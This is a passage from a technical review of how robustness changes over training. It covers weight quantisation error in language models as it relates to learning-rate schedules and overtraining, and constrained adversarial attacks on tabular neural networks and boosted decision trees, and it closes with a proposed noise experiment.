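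OLMo-7B showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it was trained on far less text for its size. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-7B had reached only about 430. If this ratio determines the turning point, OLMo-7B would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. The small models were trained on even more text for their size, with 128 billion tokens amounting to more than 4,000 per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model.

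### Rounding weights to a few bits

Developers often round a language model's weights after training to reduce its memory use, which is called post-training quantisation. A 4-bit format has 16 possible values and a 3-bit format has 8. Software usually rounds the weights in groups of about 128, with a separate scale for each group. If a group's weights lie between −0.08 and 0.08, 16 evenly spaced values are about 0.011 apart, so rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.005. If one unusually large weight stretches the range to ±0.8, the error can be ten times larger.

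Rounding a model's weights differs from adding Gaussian noise to them because the rounding errors depend on the weights. Methods such as GPTQ also choose the rounded values to change each layer's output as little as possible on sample text.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) and *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, 2024) both concluded that training on more data makes rounding more harmful. The first paper fitted formulas to more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints and used them to predict the damage to models trained on 100 trillion tokens. That is more than 300 times the length of the longest runs behind the formulas, which used 300 billion tokens.

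Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning-rate schedule explains most of this trend. They rounded hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open language models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Their measure was the relative increase in loss:

$$\frac{\text{loss after rounding}}{\text{loss before rounding}} - 1$$

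The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held its learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then reduced it to zero. The rounding error rose quickly at the start of training, stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens, and then jumped well above any earlier level when the learning rate began to fall. This error is the increase in loss from rounding divided by the loss before rounding, and the drop in the loss before rounding can't account for such a jump. If rounding always added 0.05 to the loss, a drop from 2.5 to 2.3 would raise the error only from 2.0% to 2.2%.

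To separate the two causes, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens, and reduced the rate to zero from several points in training. The error after each reduction was about the same, whether the model had been trained on 12 billion tokens or 100 billion. They also repeated part of the analysis by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues. With the original cosine schedule, the error grew noticeably as the amount of data increased. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and stayed stable in the 160-million-parameter one.

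Higher learning rates also gave smaller rounding errors, and models trained at two rates with similar validation loss could differ in how much rounding degraded them. Averaging the weights of several versions of a model helped too. For OLMo 2, another open model family, the average had a lower error than any of the individual versions.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues caution that the learning rate may not directly cause the damage. They suggest that the helpful choices lead to flatter minima, where the loss changes less when the weights move. But the link between learning rate and flatness isn't simple. Gubri and colleagues found that sharpness in image networks dropped just after the learning rate was cut and rose only later.

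Springer and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this account, because all their models ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more fragile. Their cosine schedule may partly explain this. It keeps the learning rate below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last fifth of a run, so the longest run trained at these low rates for 26 billion tokens, compared with 0.8 billion in the shortest.

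The two studies also covered different amounts of overtraining. The 160-million-parameter model saw at most 625 tokens per parameter, about a seventh of the highest ratio for the 30-million-parameter model that Springer and colleagues trained. SmolLM3 saw more than 3,000 tokens per parameter with little change in rounding error, but only while its learning rate was constant, and rerunning its final stage from an earlier point would take a large computing budget. For ordinary amounts of training, the learning-rate schedule is the better-supported explanation of rounding error. It is still unclear whether extreme overtraining adds damage of its own. Researchers could settle this with little compute by training small models at a constant learning rate, then lowering the rate over a final period of the same length for each model.

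## Tabular models: neural networks and boosted trees

Banks, hospitals and security teams keep much of their data in tables, where each row is a loan, patient or network connection and each column records a fact about it. Neural networks can classify these rows, and so can boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Early and late training are easiest to study in boosted trees, because each round adds a tree and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

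### Which changes to a row are possible

Brightening any pixel by one step still gives a valid image, but few tables allow such a change in every column. Columns also differ in scale. Income may run to hundreds of thousands while the number of credit cards rarely passes ten, so using the same budget for every column makes sense only after rescaling. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, scaled every column to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.05 is then 5% of the column's range. That range depends on the most extreme rows, so if incomes run from zero to a million, the attacker may add up to 50,000 to anyone's income.

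Separate budgets for each column avoid this problem. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes two methods for training robust trees with such limits. TREANT lets the user write rules for what the attacker can do, and GROOT lets the user set a box around each row that limits the attacker's changes.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, use four kinds of restriction:

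- Mutability: some columns are beyond the attacker's control, such as an applicant's date of birth.
- Boundaries: each column has a lowest and a highest value.
- Types: a column may hold only whole numbers, or only certain categories.
- Relations: some columns depend on others. The number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts, and a loan's monthly instalment must match its amount, interest rate and term.

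The attack turns each relation into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys it. For a rule of the form a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b), so a row with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 2. For a = b, it is |a − b|. A constrained version of PGD then raises the loss and lowers the penalties together:

$$x^{t+1} = R\left(\Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha_t\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)\right), \qquad g = \nabla_x\Big(L(\theta,x^t,y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x^t)\Big)$$

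The projection Π now enforces the boundaries as well as the budget. The repair step R rounds whole-number columns back toward their original values and recomputes any column calculated from other columns, such as the instalment. Columns the attacker can't alter get a gradient of zero.

Gradient attacks are poor at swapping categories or satisfying complicated rules, so the full attack, CAA, runs two of them and then passes the rows they fail on to a genetic search. Over 100 generations, the search favours altered rows that lower the score for the correct class, break fewer rules and stay close to the original. An altered row counts as a success only if it obeys every rule.

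### Neural networks with similar accuracy

Simonetto and colleagues used CAA on three networks designed for tables (TabTransformer, RLN and VIME), with data on phishing addresses, loan applications and botnet traffic. On each dataset, the three networks separated the classes about equally well. Their AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, ranged from 0.714 to 0.719 on loans and differed by at most 0.012 on each of the other datasets.

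Their resistance to attack differed far more. The table shows percentage accuracy after standard training, with an L2 attack budget of 0.5. It covers only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or risky loans.

| Data | TabTransformer, clean | TabTransformer, attacked | RLN, clean | RLN, attacked | VIME, clean | VIME, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 93.6 | 8.8 | 94.4 | 12.3 | 92.5 | 49.2 |
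| Loans | 70.6 | 13.5 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 66.6 | 6.6 |
| Botnet | 95.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 40.8 |

VIME was the most robust network on phishing but by far the least robust on botnet traffic. TabTransformer showed the opposite pattern, losing no accuracy under attack on botnet traffic but nearly all of it on phishing. Simonetto and colleagues describe both TabTransformer and RLN as completely robust on botnet traffic and completely vulnerable on phishing.

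TabTransformer's perfect score on the botnet dataset may be due as much to the dataset's 360 relations between columns as to the network. Neither gradient attack lowered the accuracy of any of the three networks on this dataset. Only the genetic search did, against RLN and VIME, and a better search might lower TabTransformer's accuracy too. On the loan dataset, TabTransformer had 58.4% accuracy after the first gradient attack but only 13.5% after the full attack.

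Accuracy on risky loans also doesn't measure how many good loans a model rejects. A model that rejected every loan would score 100% on risky loans under any attack. After adversarial training, TabTransformer scored 74.5% on clean risky loans and 70.8% under attack. The training may also have made the network reject more good loans, so these scores don't establish that it became robust without losing accuracy.

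### Foundation models for tables

Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, learn from large numbers of synthetic tables. They then take the user's labelled rows as part of their input and predict the label of a new row with no further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models with CAA. On the loan data, TabPFNv2 had an accuracy of 8.5% under attack and TabICL had 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model, a network called STG.

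The foundation models never trained on the loan data, so training too long on it can't explain this fragility. It must come from the pre-training, the model's design or the labelled rows in the input. The rows matter, because when Djilani and colleagues gradually replaced them with attacked versions, without changing the model's weights, accuracy under attack on loans rose from 9.9% to 41.2%. Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset had a similar effect on image networks, but those networks had to train on it.

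Both studies of tabular networks attacked finished models, so they do not show whether robustness declines during training. For a foundation model, the closest equivalent of training time may be the number of labelled rows in its input. A researcher could attack the same model with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows and see whether accuracy under attack falls as clean accuracy rises. For ordinary networks, Peng and Yang's result is more relevant, because they measured a late rise in error under attack on tabular fuel-economy data.

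### What each boosting round adds

A boosted model for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, adds up the outputs of T trees and takes the sign:

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)$$

Each boosting round adds a tree that reduces the errors left by the previous ones. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses the exponential loss. When the next tree is fitted, this loss gives a row with label $y$ and current score $F(x)$ a weight of $e^{-yF(x)}$. A row classified correctly with a score of 2 has a weight of 0.14, while a row misclassified with a score of 1 has a weight of 2.7, about 20 times as much. Late rounds therefore concentrate on the difficult rows, as late training does in a neural network.

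Boosting keeps the trees from earlier rounds, so any robust features they use remain in the model. If the model becomes more fragile, the later trees must be the cause. The step size also normally stays the same throughout a boosting run, so learning-rate cuts don't confound the comparison.

However, the first trees aren't necessarily robust. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of ten points and two columns. A split on one column classifies eight points correctly, but all ten are so close to the threshold that an attacker can make every answer wrong. A split on the other column classifies seven correctly whatever the attacker does. Ordinary training picks the first split because it is more accurate on clean data.

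Robustness also depends on where the trees place their thresholds. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, in images where more than 80% of pixel values are exactly 0 or 1. Ordinary training put almost all the thresholds very close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.01 separates pixel values of 0 and 1 just as well as a threshold of 0.5, but an attacker can move a pixel from 0 across it with a change of 0.01 instead of 0.5.

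### The exact worst case for one-split trees

A small change to a row usually leaves it in the same leaf of every tree, so the model's input gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has nothing to follow. For trees with a single split, known as stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein calculate the worst case exactly instead:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} yF(x+\delta) = \sum_k \;\min_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon} \;\sum_{s\in S_k} y f_s(x_k+\delta_k)$$

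Here $S_k$ is the set of trees that split column k. Each tree uses only one column, and an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every column independently. The lowest total score is therefore the sum of the lowest scores reachable in each column. Within a column, the score changes only at a threshold, so checking the intervals between the thresholds within reach is enough. The row is robust if the total stays above zero.

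Here is an invented row with a correct label of +1 and a budget of 0.1. Each tree adds its weight to the score if the row's value is above the threshold and subtracts it otherwise.

| Round | Column | Threshold | Row's value | Weight | Clean score so far | Worst case so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | C | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.6 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

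The attacker can lower A only to 0.70, so the first tree's vote doesn't change. B and C can both cross their thresholds, which changes the other two trees' votes from +0.6 to −0.6 each. Over the three rounds, the clean score more than doubles, but the worst-case score drops from 1.0 to −0.2, which flips the decision. The two late trees act like the weak features that the linear model learned late, because reversing one wouldn't change the decision but the attacker can reverse both.

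A late tree that splits near the row's value doesn't always reduce robustness. Suppose the third tree splits column B again, adding 0.6 when B is below 0.50 and subtracting 0.6 otherwise. The clean score is still 2.2, but the attacker can't push B below 0.40 and above 0.50 at once. The trees that split on B therefore add up to zero at worst, so the worst-case score is 1.0, the same as after the first round.

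Deeper trees combine several columns, which makes the exact problem intractable for large models. Andriushchenko and Hein instead add up the lowest outputs that each tree can reach by itself. This sum can be too pessimistic. For the two trees that split column B in opposite directions, it would count both votes as flipped and give −0.2 instead of 1.0.

They applied the exact calculation to trained models. The table shows error in per cent on three tabular datasets, for boosted stumps trained normally and for boosted stumps trained to minimise the worst-case loss.

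| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, clean | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 2.9 | 98.5 | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7 | 54.5 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 0.025 | 4.7 | 42.8 | 11.2 | 22.6 |

Deeper trees were more fragile on some datasets. On the diabetes dataset, increasing the depth of ordinary boosted trees from 2 to 4 to 8 barely changed clean error (22.7%, 22.7% and 22.1%) but raised error under attack from 44.8% to 55.2% to 83.1%. The diabetes test set had only 154 rows, but error under attack also rose on the much larger cod-rna dataset, from 37.0% at depth 2 to 49.0% at depth 8. The pattern did not hold for every image dataset.

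Andriushchenko and Hein do not plot robust error by round for ordinary training. They mention that the most robust models trained with Chen and colleagues' method usually came from the first 40 rounds, but that method chooses its splits to withstand attack, so any later decline would be closer to robust overfitting.

### Attack distance as trees are added

Chen and colleagues measured ordinary boosted trees at several points in a single run. They report the average L-infinity distance an attack had to move an input to change a correct answer. A smaller distance means a more fragile model.

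| Dataset | Columns | Trees, early and late | Distance, early | Distance, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype (forest types) | 54 | 20 and 200 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| cod-rna | 8 | 20 and 200 | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 10 and 20 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Sensorless (motor faults) | 48 | 3 and 30 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 1 and 10 | 0.215 | 0.241 |
| webspam | 254 | 10 and 100 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
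| MNIST digits | 784 | 20 and 200 | 0.033 | 0.072 |

More rounds made the model easier to attack on three datasets, made little difference on one, and made it harder to attack on three. Chen and colleagues note that added trees generally help on pictures of digits and clothing but can hurt on other datasets. The diabetes and breast cancer figures come from only 100 test rows each.

On covtype, the average distance fell gradually, dropping or holding steady at each of the ten points measured. Clean accuracy rose from 82.8% to 93.0% over the same rounds, and the rows the model newly classified correctly probably lie close to a boundary, which would by itself lower the average. But even if all of these rows had a distance of zero, the average would have fallen only to about 0.059. Some rows must therefore have become easier to attack, unless the model also began misclassifying many of the rows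 that were hardest to attack early on.

The increases are harder to trust because the attack used for the table can miss the shortest distance. It picks a direction, finds how far the row must move in that direction before the model's answer changes, and then adjusts the direction to shorten the distance. For five ordinary models, Chen and colleagues also computed the true minimum distance with a much slower exact method.

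| Dataset | Trees | Distance found by search | True minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.215 | 0.201 | 1.1 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 1.3 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| cod-rna | 80 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 1,000 | 0.168 | 0.064 | 2.6 |

The search overestimated the distance more for models with more trees. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of trees may not be the cause. If the number of trees is the cause, the error also grows as trees are added within a single run, and the true declines on covtype and cod-rna are larger than the measured ones. Much of the apparent gain on MNIST could then come from the attack getting worse as the model grows, as happened with PGD on networks after very long training.

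Two models can also have the same average distance but different robust errors. If two rows have distances of 0.05 each under one model and 0.01 and 0.09 under the other, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can cause an error only on the row at 0.01. Researchers could settle the question for stumps by computing the exact robust error after every round. Andriushchenko and Hein's calculation took 69 milliseconds for all 271,617 test rows of cod-rna with a model of 16 stumps, so a curve over several hundred rounds would need little computing time.

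### Random noise in the columns

These studies of tables measure deliberate attacks, but many errors in real tables are accidents, such as a mistyped digit or an income rounded to the nearest thousand. Accidental errors could have a different effect over training. In the three-round example, suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every column. Column B crosses its threshold about 16% of the time and column C about 12%. Both must cross for the answer to change, which happens about 2% of the time, whereas an attacker with a budget of 0.1 succeeds every time. When the model has had only one or two rounds, noise almost never causes an error. Noise therefore also causes more errors as rounds are added, but far fewer than an attack does.

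An experiment on real data would have to follow both kinds of change through the same run:

1. Train a tabular network at a constant learning rate and save it after every epoch. Train boosted trees on the same data and save the model after every round.
2. Add noise to each numerical column in proportion to its usual measurement error, and occasionally swap categories that people often confuse. Include columns that an attacker can't alter, since a clerk can still mistype a date of birth.
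3. Recompute the columns that depend on others, such as the loan instalment, and draw again if a row breaks a rule.
4. Measure accuracy at every checkpoint on the same noisy rows, and separately on those that both an early and a late checkpoint classify correctly without noise.
5. Run a constrained attack on the same checkpoints at several small budgets, and use the exact calculation for stumps.

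The experiment should use at least two noise strengths, because the late rise in the linear model's error depended on how strong the noise was. It also needs many random seeds to separate a trend from differences between runs. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026), a study of image classification and time-series forecasting, uses "robustness" to refer to those differences, so its results on training length concern the spread between seeds, not resistance to altered inputs.
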